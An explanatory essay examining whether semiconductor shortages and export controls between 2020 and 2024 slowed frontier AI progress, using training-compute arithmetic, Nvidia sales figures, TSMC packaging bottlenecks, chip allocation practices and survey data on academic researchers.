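# Did hardware scarcity between 2020 and 2024 slow frontier AI progress?

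## What would it mean for a chip shortage to slow AI?

Developers train and run AI models on accelerators, such as Nvidia's A100 and H100 and Google's TPUs, which are chips that carry out many simple calculations at once. Researchers call the computing power of these chips "compute", and the leading models have used far more of it every year for more than a decade. Three things made chips scarce between 2020 and 2024.

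The pandemic semiconductor shortage ran from 2020 into 2022. The US Commerce Department's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* (January 2022) describes a surge in demand for electronics that coincided with factory fires, winter storms and Covid closures. A shortage of accelerators followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and lasted through 2023 into 2024. Shilov (2023) reported in *TSMC* that the Taiwanese company, which makes Nvidia's chips, expected this shortage to last another year and a half. The bottleneck was advanced packaging (CoWoS), the step that joins processor and memory chips into one unit. The US government also deliberately created a scarcity in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) announced on 7 October 2022 that sellers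 would need licences to send advanced AI chips, and many of the tools for making them, to China.

Did any of this slow AI down? That depends on what a shortage takes away, and on what "slow" means.

### What goes into a training run

A training run is the single process that produces a model's parameters, the numbers that fix its behaviour, from data. Its size is a count of FLOP, short for floating-point operations, each of which is one piece of arithmetic on decimal numbers. Four quantities multiply to give it:

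FLOP = number of chips × peak speed per chip × share of that speed actually used × time

The share of peak speed that chips reach matters because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. *Estimation*, the manual for the research group Epoch AI's database of AI models, gives 30 to 50 percent as typical for large runs. One of its examples is ImageGPT, an OpenAI image model from 2020. OpenAI reported about 2,500 days of work by a single V100, an older Nvidia chip with a peak of 125 trillion FLOP per second. At 30 percent of peak, that comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

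Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. If OpenAI used 25,000 A100s, each with a peak of about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, and got 35 percent of that speed, the run took roughly 90 days. With half the chips, it would have taken about 180 days. A developer who is short of chips can therefore still finish a run of the same size by training for longer or by getting closer to each chip's peak speed.

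Scarcity can also reduce the share of a chip's peak speed that developers get in training. The H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, has the same peak speed but slower memory and slower links to other chips. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) therefore assume that Chinese developers get only 15 to 35 percent of the H800's peak speed in the main phase of training.

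A company needs its accelerators for much more than the final training run. It also needs them for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on inference in 2024. OpenAI also spent roughly $5 billion on research and development compute that year, and Denain and Wu attribute 9.6 percent of that to the final runs behind released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. They find that the final runs' share was 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies. These are shares of money, and since experiments use chips less efficiently, the final runs' share of actual FLOP is probably higher. Still, a company short of chips can cut a lot of other work before it shrinks its flagship run, so the compute used in that run can hold steady even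 as the company cuts the experiments behind its next model.

### Algorithms as a second multiplier

AI progress depends on better methods as well as raw FLOP. *Algorithmic efficiency*, as *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) uses the term, determines how much compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. If a new method reaches the same test score with half the FLOP, efficiency has doubled. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) multiplies FLOP by algorithmic efficiency and calls the product "effective compute". By that measure, the largest AI experiments in 2018 had 7.5 million times as much compute as those in 2012.

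Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed the *compute-equivalent gain* as a common unit for comparing better techniques with more chips. Suppose a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP scores 60 percent on a test, and adding a technique raises its score to 70 percent with no extra compute. If the model would have needed 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training to score 70 percent without the technique, the gain is 5.

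Toolformer, one of their real cases, is a fairly small language model that was trained to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. This extra training took about 0.1 percent as much compute as the model's original training. Toolformer then beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, although GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute. On those tests, the gain was therefore equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold.

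A single number for a technique's gain can mislead because the gain can depend on the task and the size of the training run. A calculator helps with arithmetic but not translation, whereas extra training compute tends to help with most tasks. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that some of the most important improvements are worth more in larger runs.

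### Four things people mean by "slowed"

Someone who says that a chip shortage slowed AI may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

Slowing AI could mean that frontier models, which are among the most capable in the world when released, arrive later. On this reading, the best model in mid-2024, for example, was weaker than it would have been with plentiful chips. This is the strongest claim and the hardest to establish, because it concerns the leading developers as a group.

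A shortage may instead change which company leads. When TSMC can package only so many H100s, a chip that one company fails to get goes to another buyer. One developer falls behind, another moves up, and the world's best model may appear on the same day as it would have anyway. There is plenty of room for such shifts, since Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that even OpenAI accounted for only 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Export controls are meant to shift the lead between countries in the same way.

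A chip shortage may delay products without slowing research, so AI progress can seem slower to users than to researchers. A company short of chips can limit how much each customer uses, postpone a video feature or hold back a finished model, and still train the next one on schedule. It can also take chips from research to keep customers happy, in which case the slowdown may not appear until a later generation of models.

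The last possibility is that developers find substitutes. They get more out of each chip or invent a method that needs fewer FLOP, and effective compute recovers without the missing chips. But developers with plenty of chips look for better methods too, and can apply them to larger runs. So an efficient model from a laboratory short of chips counts as substitution only if the shortage led to improvements that would otherwise have come later or not at all.

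These effects can easily occur together. Export controls might leave the world frontier where it was and set Chinese developers back by a year, part of which they then recover through better algorithms.

### Why growth and complaints both mislead

A shortage means that buyers want more than sellers can supply, which can happen even while supply is climbing steeply. The growth of AI compute through the shortages therefore does not show, as is commonly argued, that they mattered little. According to the Commerce Department, chip factories ran at over 90 percent of capacity from the second quarter of 2020 through 2021, and buyers still reported that supply was not keeping up with their demand. Nvidia's AI sales rose more than fourfold in 2023, the year TSMC warned of another eighteen months of scarcity. The pattern continued after 2024. In mid-2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported that the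 record for computing capacity in a single data center had doubled every seven months since August 2024, and that demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.

The effect of a shortage on compute is the gap between actual compute and the *counterfactual*, the path compute would have followed without the scarcity. If buyers' chip supply grew fourfold in a year when it would otherwise have grown eightfold, the shortage left them with half the compute they would have had. Nobody can observe the eightfold path, so researchers have to estimate it, and most disagreements about these episodes are about that estimate.

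Complaints about chip shortages tend to exaggerate how much scarcity slowed AI. A company that says chips are short means that it would buy more at the current price, which is true of almost any company in a boom. Buyers who expect rationing also have a reason to order more than they need, so the backlog of orders can overstate real demand. Most importantly, complaints don't show what the company would have done with more chips, or whether a rival was doing the same thing with them instead.

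In late 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told users that GPT-5 would probably not come that year. NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says new AI model is taking a while* quotes his explanation that the models had "gotten quite complex" and that "we can't ship as many things in parallel as we'd like to". That could describe a lack of chips, a lack of engineers or a hard technical problem. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that the model, released in August 2025, was constrained by compute for experiments, time, and the supply of good data for the last stage of training. More chips would have relaxed only some of these constraints.

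### From missing chips to months of delay

Suppose that compute would have grown by a factor *g* every year, and that scarcity leaves developers with only 1/*s* of what they would have had. Call *s* the shortfall factor. The delay is the time that compute needs to grow by a factor of *s*, which gives:

delay in years = ln(*s*) / ln(*g*)

This example assumes that training compute grows fivefold a year, a round figure slightly above Epoch AI's estimate for notable models since 2010. A developer who is 20 percent short of compute has a shortfall factor of 1/0.8 = 1.25, so the delay is ln(1.25)/ln(5) = 0.14 years, or about 1.7 months. The delay is about 5 months for a developer with half the compute it needs and about 17 months for one with a tenth.

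These delays are short for such large shortages because compute grew so fast. When compute multiplies by five every year, it makes up a missing half quickly. If it had only doubled each year, making up the same half would have taken twelve months. So a modest shortage in a fast-growing field can be very painful for the people in it while barely delaying progress.

The formula assumes that growth resumes at its old rate, so the lost months are never made up. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, written about legal limits on training runs, compares this model with the opposite one, in which developers jump back to the path they would have been on as soon as the restriction ends, and concludes that the truth lies somewhere between the two. It gives some reasons to doubt a complete catch-up. A very large run goes better for a team that did one a tenth the size the year before, and good models bring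 in the revenue, investment and staff needed for the next ones. A physical shortage probably leaves even less room for a rebound than a legal limit does, because there is no stockpile of chips to use when it ends.

Scarcity might also keep slowing growth, in which case the delay accumulates. If compute grows by a factor of about 2.2 a year instead of 5, which is half the rate on a logarithmic scale, then after two years it has grown 5-fold instead of 25-fold, and developers are a year behind.

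The formula also assumes that capability follows compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) defend a version of this assumption in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measure capability by the length of the software tasks, in human working time, that AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate. In their model, better algorithms come from experiments, which need compute, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth of task length. Under this model, a shortage that sets training and experiments back by five months soon puts algorithms, and therefore capability, five months behind too. As a check, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Task length rose with training compute at a similar rate in both, though it levelled off somewhat for the largest models, and they don't consider the evidence decisive.

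The length of the delay depends on how much compute algorithmic progress needs. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concludes that caps on compute alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically. In the extreme case, chip supply has no effect on how fast methods improve, and they keep improving at Whitfill and colleagues' estimated rate of 3.5-fold a year. Effective compute then grows 17.5-fold a year, so having half the compute delays progress by about 3 months instead of 5, and having a tenth delays it by about 10 months instead of 17.

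*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses a different rule, in which the pace of progress rises with the square root of research compute. A laboratory with half the chips would then move at about 71 percent of its normal speed, and the progress lost would depend on both the depth and the length of the shortage. The model describes a future in which AI does much of the research, so its square-root rule is not a measurement of how compute affected progress from 2020 to 2024. Models trained with more compute are also sometimes less capable. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI very likely used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 performed better on many useful tasks.

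Another implicit assumption is that developers keep the length of their training runs and the division of their chips fixed, when they can change both. With half its A100s, OpenAI could have waited five months for its stock to double and then trained GPT-4 in the usual three, or started immediately and finished three months late. Starting immediately would have been faster, but it would have tied up the whole cluster for twice as long, leaving less compute for experiments and customers.

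Even a delay of five months would be hard to see in the data. Epoch AI's most reliable estimates of a model's training compute may still be off by a factor of three in either direction, which equals about eight months of growth at a fivefold annual rate. For GPT-4, whose size Epoch AI had to infer from secondhand reports, the estimate may be off by a factor of 31, or just over two years of growth.

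## Did the pandemic chip shortage of 2020–2022 reach AI training?

The pandemic shortage hit carmakers and gamers much harder than AI developers. In spring 2020 carmakers expected a long slump and cancelled chip orders, while people stuck at home bought laptops and games consoles. Chip factories gave their spare capacity to electronics companies, and when car sales recovered later that year, carmakers had to wait behind them for chips. Supply couldn't catch up quickly because chips take months to make and factories take years to build. In early 2021, a winter storm in Texas and a fire at a Japanese car-chip plant shut down production. The Commerce Department found that the median buyer's stock of important chips fell from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five in 2021.

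The Commerce Department found the worst shortages in older kinds of chip, such as the simple controllers that run a car's windows and brakes. Manufacturers make many of these on processes of 40 nanometres or more, where a larger number means an older generation of technology. Few companies wanted to build new factories for such cheap parts. The shortage affected Nvidia indirectly. Its automotive revenue in the quarter that ended in January 2022 was 14 percent lower than a year earlier, and Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2022 Results* lists carmakers' supply problems as one of the reasons.

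Gaming graphics cards ran short mainly because demand jumped. Nvidia launched its GeForce RTX 30 cards in autumn 2020, and its *Earnings Call Transcript* (2021) records that the whole range was hard to keep in stock that winter. Cryptocurrency miners wanted the cards too. Analysts estimated that miners accounted for $100 million to $300 million of Nvidia's revenue that quarter. Nvidia wrote software that halved the mining speed of its next card, the RTX 3060, so that more would reach gamers.

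### Why accelerators fared better

Nvidia's best accelerator, the A100, and its gaming cards came from different factories. TSMC made the A100 on its 7-nanometre process (Nvidia, 2020). Samsung made the chip in the RTX 3080 and 3090 on its 8-nanometre process, according to Nvidia's white paper on that chip. A rush for gaming cards therefore didn't directly take production capacity from the A100. The split wasn't complete, since Nvidia also used the Samsung chip in the A40, a data-centre card. The split also doesn't show that Nvidia had run out of capacity at TSMC. HWCooling's *Ampere deep dive* considers it more likely that Nvidia chose Samsung because its chips cost less.

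Separate factories can't be the whole explanation, because TSMC's 7-nanometre lines were busy as well. They made the processors for the PlayStation 5 and the new Xbox, consoles that shoppers struggled to find for well over a year. Nvidia had an advantage over most other buyers of that capacity because each of its chips was worth more.

About 60 A100 chips, at 826 square millimetres each, fit on one of TSMC's 300-millimetre silicon wafers. At roughly $10,000 each, they could sell for $600,000. About 85 of the RTX 3080's chips fit on a wafer, and at that card's launch price of $699 they would bring in about $60,000. Some chips on every wafer have defects, so the true figures are lower, but Nvidia designed the A100 to use only 108 of the chip's 128 processing blocks, so a chip with a few faulty blocks could still be used. A 7-nanometre wafer cost very roughly $10,000 at the time. If TSMC had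 doubled that price, each A100 would have cost Nvidia a few hundred dollars more, which it could easily have absorbed.

Nvidia's accounts also support this. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, rose in the year to January 2021. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2021 Results* attributes this mainly to selling more data-centre products and fewer car products. It also describes capacity and components as limited "particularly in Gaming".

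Data-centre customers also planned ahead. Nvidia sells gaming cards through card makers and distributors, and often can't tell who ends up with them, but it deals directly with the big data-centre buyers. In February 2021 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told investors that the company as a whole couldn't meet demand, but that data centres shouldn't have a supply problem if everyone planned well. Buyers still had to wait for A100s. On the same call, an analyst recalled that the time between order and delivery had been six months or more in the previous quarter. A wait like that delays a training run only if the developer orders the chips too late.

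Nvidia made its own commitments earlier and earlier. Its outstanding obligations to suppliers rose from $2.54 billion in January 2021 to $9 billion a year later, an increase it attributed to longer lead times. By May 2022, according to Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2022), they had reached $9.59 billion, more than a full quarter's revenue. In the three months to May, its prepayments to suppliers grew from $1.84 billion to $3.06 billion. Not all of this was a response to scarcity, since Huang also cited upcoming product launches when an analyst asked about the jump. But few carmakers' suppliers could have tied up that much cash for chips they would receive months later.

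### What the sales figures can show

Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose 124 percent to $6.7 billion in its fiscal 2021, which ended in January 2021. Much of the rise came from buying Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment, in April 2020. Mellanox contributed about $1.7 billion, or 10 percent of the whole company's revenue. Without it, data-centre revenue grew by almost 70 percent. Total data-centre revenue then rose another 58 percent to $10.6 billion in fiscal 2022, and in the quarter that ended on 1 May 2022 it was $3.75 billion, up 83 percent on a year earlier.

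The computing power that Nvidia sold probably grew faster than its revenue. In the arithmetic used most in AI training, the A100's peak speed is two and a half times that of the V100 it replaced. AI buyers as a group therefore got far more compute every year during the global chip shortage.

Data-centre customers could still have wanted more chips than they got, even though sales to them were rising. Nvidia's gaming revenue rose 61 percent in fiscal 2022, slightly faster than its data-centre revenue, while shops were short of gaming cards all year.

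### Networks ran short before the chips did

By early 2022 the shortage had reached data centres, and networking equipment was the worst affected. Large training runs need fast links between their accelerators. Nvidia's eight-GPU servers had one connection per GPU to InfiniBand, the high-speed network that Mellanox made, so a cluster of 16,000 GPUs would need 16,000 connections at the servers alone, plus switches and cables.

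On Nvidia's February 2022 earnings call, an analyst asked whether a lack of wafers had held back data-centre sales (*Earnings Call Transcript*, 2022). Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, said networking was the part of the business that had suffered most. Huang said more generally that demand exceeded supply, and expected supply to improve every quarter. In May, while discussing cloud companies, Kress said that "Customers remain supply constrained in their infrastructure needs" (*Q1 FY2023 Earnings Call*, 2022). Huang blamed the networking shortage partly on small components such as transceivers, connectors and cables. Stocks of gaming cards had nearly returned to normal by then, so the shortage was easing for gamers while cloud companies were still short of supply.

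Kress's remark is the best evidence that the pandemic shortage affected AI, but she didn't say whether customers lacked accelerators or the parts around them. The cloud companies she was describing had more than doubled their spending with Nvidia in a year, and they used the equipment to recommend products and videos, recognise speech and rent computing power to others, as well as to train language models. She was also talking to investors, who like to hear that demand exceeds supply.

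In January 2022, Meta announced a research cluster with about 6,000 A100s, which it planned to expand to 16,000 later that year. Its engineers wrote that the pandemic and the wafer shortage had made it hard to get chips, GPUs and optical parts, though they went from first plans to a working cluster in about a year and a half. Meta did not announce that the expansion was finished until May 2023. Scarce parts may explain some of the delay, but so might slow construction or a late announcement.

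### The four big runs

Four training runs show how the largest models grew in this period. For comparison, the last column gives the number of A100s needed to finish each run in 90 days, assuming the chips ran at 35 percent of their peak speed.

| Model and developer | When | Hardware | FLOP | A100s needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, OpenAI | Published May 2020 | Nvidia V100s in a Microsoft cluster | 3.1 × 10²³ | 370 |
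| Gopher, DeepMind | Trained November–December 2020 | 4,096 Google TPU v3 chips | 6.3 × 10²³ | 740 |
| PaLM, Google | Published April 2022 | 6,144 Google TPU v4 chips | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 3,000 |
| GPT-4, OpenAI | Finished training August 2022 | About 25,000 A100s, according to secondhand reports | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 25,000 |

The developers' papers on GPT-3, Gopher and PaLM don't report a delay for lack of chips. This is unsurprising for GPT-3 and Gopher. OpenAI trained GPT-3 before the shortage took hold, on a type of chip that Nvidia had launched in 2017. DeepMind, which belongs to Google, trained Gopher on a type of TPU introduced in 2018. Google designs these chips itself, so it never had to wait for Nvidia's, although it depends on outside factories to make its own.

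PaLM and GPT-4 are the runs the shortage could have affected, because their developers needed many recent chips and had to obtain them in 2021 and 2022. OpenAI published nothing about GPT-4's hardware, so the lack of reported delays is very weak evidence that there were none.

### Were developers short of chips or of reasons to buy them?

Before ChatGPT, nobody had shown that a large language model could earn back a nine-figure training bill. The size of these runs may therefore have depended on how much developers were willing to spend, and only rarely on chip supply.

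The hardware OpenAI had in 2020 supports this explanation, because it allowed a much larger run than the one OpenAI chose to do for GPT-3. Microsoft announced in May of that year that it had built OpenAI a cluster with 10,000 GPUs. If these were all V100s running at 30 percent of their peak speed, the whole cluster could have trained GPT-3 in about ten days. In 90 days it could have done a run of 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is nine times the size of GPT-3 and larger than PaLM, which Google published two years later.

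Money probably wasn't the only reason, but the other likely reasons weren't a shortage of chips either. A 90-day run would have kept every other project off the cluster. OpenAI's engineers would also have had to keep 10,000 GPUs working together for that long, and a model that big might have failed in ways nobody had seen before.

Google also seems to have had compute to spare. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in May 2021 that the company would soon have dozens of TPU v4 pods, each with 4,096 chips. Google trained PaLM on the equivalent of one and a half pods. Most of the others were presumably used for Google's own products and cloud customers, but Google could have found a third or fourth pod if it had badly wanted a larger PaLM.

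The shortage's effect on GPT-4 is harder to judge. At $10,000 each, 25,000 A100s would have cost $250 million, a little over 2 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for fiscal 2022. Even in a tight market, a buyer as large as Microsoft could probably have secured that many by ordering early, leaving other customers to wait. Getting all the chips and networking into one place by a particular month would have been harder, and Nvidia's remarks about networking make a delay of some months plausible. Nobody outside OpenAI and Microsoft can say whether there was a delay. If there was, it held up a training run that was already about eight times as large as PaLM's.

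Nvidia's sales at the end of 2022 are also evidence against a long queue of AI developers. Nvidia (2023) reported data-centre revenue of $3.62 billion for the quarter that ended in January 2023. That was 6 percent less than in the previous quarter, and slightly less than in the spring, when Kress had described customers as short of supply. If developers had been waiting for A100s all year, sales should have climbed as supply improved. The dip may have other causes, since the US had restricted sales to China in October and some buyers may have been waiting for the H100, which was just starting to ship. Even so, sales were flat just before AI companies began to order more accelerators than TSMC's packaging lines could handle.

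## What did the AI chip shortage of 2023–2024 do to AI companies?

ChatGPT gave many companies their first reason to buy AI chips. Within months of its release, Microsoft, Google, Meta and dozens of start-ups wanted to train language models or run them for customers. Nvidia's quarterly data-centre revenue was flat during 2022, then nearly tripled in six months to $10.3 billion in the quarter ending in July 2023. Six months later it was $18.4 billion.

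Most buyers wanted Nvidia's new H100. Pascal (2023), in *Nvidia H100 GPUs*, put it at about 2.3 times the A100's speed in training and 3.5 times in inference. The post went viral that August and describes in great detail how the shortage looked at the time. Much of it comes from unnamed cloud executives, founders and engineers, so parts are closer to well-informed rumour than to fact.

Pascal also estimated total demand at about 432,000 H100s, worth some $15 billion, based on guesses such as 50,000 for OpenAI, 22,000 for the start-up Inflection AI and 30,000 for each of the big cloud companies. The total counts some chips twice, once for the cloud company that buys them and once for the customer that rents them. Even with the double counting, $15 billion is only slightly more than Nvidia's data-centre sales between August and October 2023. If the estimate was about right, buyers that summer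 wanted roughly three months of Nvidia's output at its new pace. The queue lasted much longer because they kept wanting more chips.

### Why Nvidia couldn't simply make more

An H100 passes through several companies before anyone can use it. TSMC makes the processor on a version of its 5-nanometre process. Memory companies make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips. TSMC then sets the processor and several memory stacks side by side on a thin sheet of silicon that carries the wiring between them, and bonds the sheet to a base that connects to a circuit board. This packaging step is called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). Companies such as Dell and Supermicro then install the finished chips in servers, usually eight in each.

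The memory has to be this close to keep the processor supplied with data. Phones and laptops don't need this kind of packaging, so TSMC had built far less capacity for CoWoS than for making processors.

TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, told Nikkei in September 2023 that the AI chips themselves weren't scarce. "It is the shortage of our CoWoS capacity," Shilov quotes him as saying, referring to TSMC's chip-packaging process. A retired industry professional had already given Pascal the same explanation anonymously. Liu's account is first-hand, since his company did the packaging.

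ASE and Amkor, which package chips for many manufacturers, had similar technology but were slow to help. Industry analysts thought they held back because the work was risky and paid poorly. A mistake on a large AI package can destroy hundreds or thousands of dollars' worth of processors and memory, whereas a mistake on an ordinary processor ruins one chip. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, planned to double CoWoS capacity in 2024 and expected the shortage to ease towards the end of that year. TSMC was also planning a packaging plant costing nearly $2.9 billion, but it was rumoured not to open until 2027.

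Memory was the next constraint. Pascal believed that Nvidia bought all or most of the H100's high-bandwidth memory from SK Hynix and wanted more than SK Hynix was making. Samsung and Micron, the other two suppliers, hadn't yet managed to increase production. More packaging lines would therefore have increased H100 output only until Nvidia ran short of memory.

One of Pascal's contacts estimated that an H100 took about six months from the start of production until it was ready for sale. The estimate is weak, since Pascal asked readers to confirm it, but it fits Nvidia's sales record. Nvidia had ordered the chips it could sell in spring 2023 around the time ChatGPT came out. In May, its finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had secured much more supply for the second half of the year, and its sales rose sharply then.

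### How long buyers waited and what they paid

Liu said that TSMC could meet about 80 percent of its customers' needs. If that left AI developers 20 percent short of compute, it set them back a little under two months, with compute growing fivefold a year. This estimate is very rough. TSMC's customers are chip designers such as Nvidia and AMD, whose orders already reflected what they thought they could get. Liu also had good reason to reassure them. The 80 percent is also an average, so every developer may have got most of its order, or some may have got everything and others nothing.

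Lead times, the waits between ordering a chip and receiving it, fell quickly as the worst of the shortage passed. At the peak in 2023, buyers waited 8 to 11 months for an H100. By February 2024 the wait was 3 to 4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Buyers of Nvidia's highest-end H100 AI GPU are reportedly reselling them*, which relied on reporting by The Information. Klotz (2024), in *Nvidia's H100 AI GPU shortages ease as lead times drop*, reported a wait of 8 to 12 weeks, citing Terence Liao, who ran Dell's business in Taiwan. If an H100 really took six months to make, buyers in 2024 were getting chips that Nvidia had started before they ordered them, so supply had begun to run ahead of new orders, at least for ordinary buyers.

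Some developers of the largest models were still waiting several months for the big clusters they needed, according to Tom's Hardware, and Klotz described OpenAI and similar companies as the last customers struggling with supply. A cloud company with a few hundred spare H100s could supply a small firm, but not a laboratory that wanted 20,000 in one building.

Rental prices fell too. Cheah (2024), in *$2 H100s*, wrote that an H100 cost $8 an hour in 2023, when one was available. By October 2024, seven resale markets offered them for less than $2. By Pascal's figures, a typical eight-GPU server cost about $46,000 per H100. Before electricity and building costs, an owner who rented out an H100 around the clock would earn that back in eight months at $8 an hour, but would need more than two and a half years at $2.

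Willison (2024) summarised Cheah's reasons for the fall. Companies were reselling reserved chips they no longer needed. Many customers were adapting open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and that takes far fewer chips than training a model from scratch. Fewer start-ups were trying to build their own large models.

The drop in H100 rental prices from $8 to $2 an hour probably exaggerates how much costs changed for large developers. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that most rentals happen under private contracts of six months or more, and that public prices for short rentals lag behind contract prices and move in jumps. Frontier companies signed long contracts, so few of them would have paid either price. The short-term price mattered most to newcomers. An H100 is 2.3 times as fast as an A100, so a training run the size of GPT-4's would take about 23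 million H100 hours, costing about $190 million at $8 an hour and $47 million at $2.

Accelerators are scarce again in late 2026. According to SemiAnalysis, the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $2.95 for the H100 in late November and $9.52 for the newer B200. New orders for the B300 face waits of 26 to 40 weeks, Faisal (2026) writes in *Nvidia B300 Orders Now Face Waits of Up to 40 Weeks*, citing Taiwan's Commercial Times. Memory is now the biggest bottleneck that Nvidia names, Martin (2026) reports in *What Nvidia’s Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania*.

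### Who got the chips

Nvidia raised prices somewhat, but kept the H100 well below the price at which demand would have fallen to match supply. In April 2023, VentureBeat reported a price of up to $30,603 for an H100, and even higher prices on eBay. When buyers pay resellers more than the manufacturer charges, it suggests the manufacturer's price is too low to clear the market. Nvidia may have accepted this because selling to the highest bidders could have sent most H100s to a few giant companies, several of which were designing their own chips to replace Nvidia's.

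So Nvidia decided how to divide its chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has always closely watched how they are split among cloud customers, according to The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia*. Pascal, citing mostly anonymous executives, reports that each cloud company had an allocation but could get more by naming the customer who would use the chips, if Nvidia liked that customer. Nvidia tended to favor famous brands and start-ups with well-known founders. Large orders with money up front also helped.

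CoreWeave, a young company that rents out GPUs, did especially well. It was the first cloud provider to offer H100s, and Nvidia had invested in it. Pascal estimated that customers had booked 35,000 to 40,000 of its H100s, many of them not yet running, while Google Cloud had about 25,000. Pascal and one of the executives suspected that Nvidia favoured clouds such as CoreWeave and Oracle because, unlike Google and Amazon, they weren't selling rival chips. Pascal labelled this speculation. Google had its own TPUs, so it may have wanted fewer H100s, and CoreWeave, which did little besides renting out GPUs, may have been quicker to commit its money.

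Nvidia's policy seemed to spread chips among more sellers, but it did much less to spread them among users. Whatever Nvidia intended, Microsoft ended up using many of CoreWeave's chips. Parekh (2023), in *OpenAI "is heavily GPU limited at present"*, wrote that Microsoft had placed advance orders worth billions with CoreWeave. When CoreWeave applied to list its shares in 2025, it disclosed that Microsoft, which also supplied OpenAI, had provided 62 percent of its 2024 revenue.

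The largest buyers took most of the supply. TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s H100 AI Chip No Longer Out of Reach* (2024) projected that Microsoft, Google, Amazon's cloud business and Meta would account for more than 60 percent of demand for high-end AI servers in 2024.

Start-ups had a harder time finding chips. Pascal's contacts said in August 2023 that Microsoft's and Google's clouds were effectively out of capacity for anyone who wanted hundreds or thousands of H100s, and that Amazon's was close to it. Start-ups turned to CoreWeave, Lambda and other small clouds, where they typically signed three-year contracts worth $10 million to $50 million. Some got chips through their investors. Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, who fund young technology companies, bought a cluster of 2,512 H100s in 2023 for the start-ups they backed.

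The shortage led some companies to buy GPUs before they needed them, which made it worse. One cloud executive told Pascal that companies had begun to hoard GPUs as protection against competitors. Others ordered early because they feared there would be none left later. The resales of early 2024 support this account. Tom's Hardware attributed them partly to the cost of keeping unused H100s, so some of the chips that developers couldn't get in 2023 had gone to companies with no urgent use for them.

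Chips also went to companies that used them but didn't last. Inflection raised $1.3 billion in June 2023 from investors including Nvidia and Microsoft, and its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, told Pascal that it would have 22,000 H100s running by December. That cluster would probably have matched the one that trained GPT-4, since 22,000 H100s have roughly the computing power of 50,000 A100s. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of his staff, and Inflection stopped competing to build the best general models.

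### Universities, and researchers who needed few chips

University researchers were in a weak position because they lacked the money and fame that Nvidia looked for. In January 2024 the US government opened a trial version of the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing for researchers. CSET, a research group at Georgetown University, estimated that the first six systems in the pool were equivalent to about 5,000 H100s. The same month, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would have 350,000 H100s by the end of the year.

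But most researchers don't train large language models. *The Main Resource is the Human* (2023), CSET's report on a survey of AI researchers in the US, concluded that talent limited them more than compute did. The survey ran mainly in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release, so it describes conditions before the shortage changed them.

*Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the same survey, gives the fullest figures. Respondents chose their most significant project of the past five years. Ninety percent rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to its success, while 52 percent said this of large amounts of compute. If their budget doubled, about half said they would first hire more people, and about a fifth said they would first buy compute.

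Still, over the previous two years, 76 percent of respondents had changed a project at least sometimes because they had too little compute. But 43 percent had never turned a project down for that reason, probably in part because researchers get used to choosing questions they have enough compute to study. One respondent described deliberately picking projects where compute wasn't an obstacle, and thought there were several lifetimes' worth of them.

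University researchers were more likely than industry researchers to say their need for computing power had grown faster than their access to it. The two groups reported using about the same number of GPU-hours for their most demanding project, although Gelles and colleagues point out that the academics may have been using cheaper, slower GPUs.

CSET's survey provides little evidence about companies at the frontier. It received 533 usable responses, 123 of them incomplete, from a pool of about 31,000 people, and two-thirds of those who finished worked at universities. The top category for a single project was more than 500,000 GPU-hours, and so few people chose it that the researchers merged it with the one below for their analysis. GPT-4's training run plausibly used 25,000 A100s for 90 days, or 54 million GPU-hours.

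In the survey, people who used more compute worried more about getting enough of it and changed their plans more often for lack of it. Gelles and colleagues caution that these may be people who chose compute-intensive work to begin with. That caveat matters little for judging the effects of a chip shortage, because frontier model developers are the extreme case of people who made that choice.

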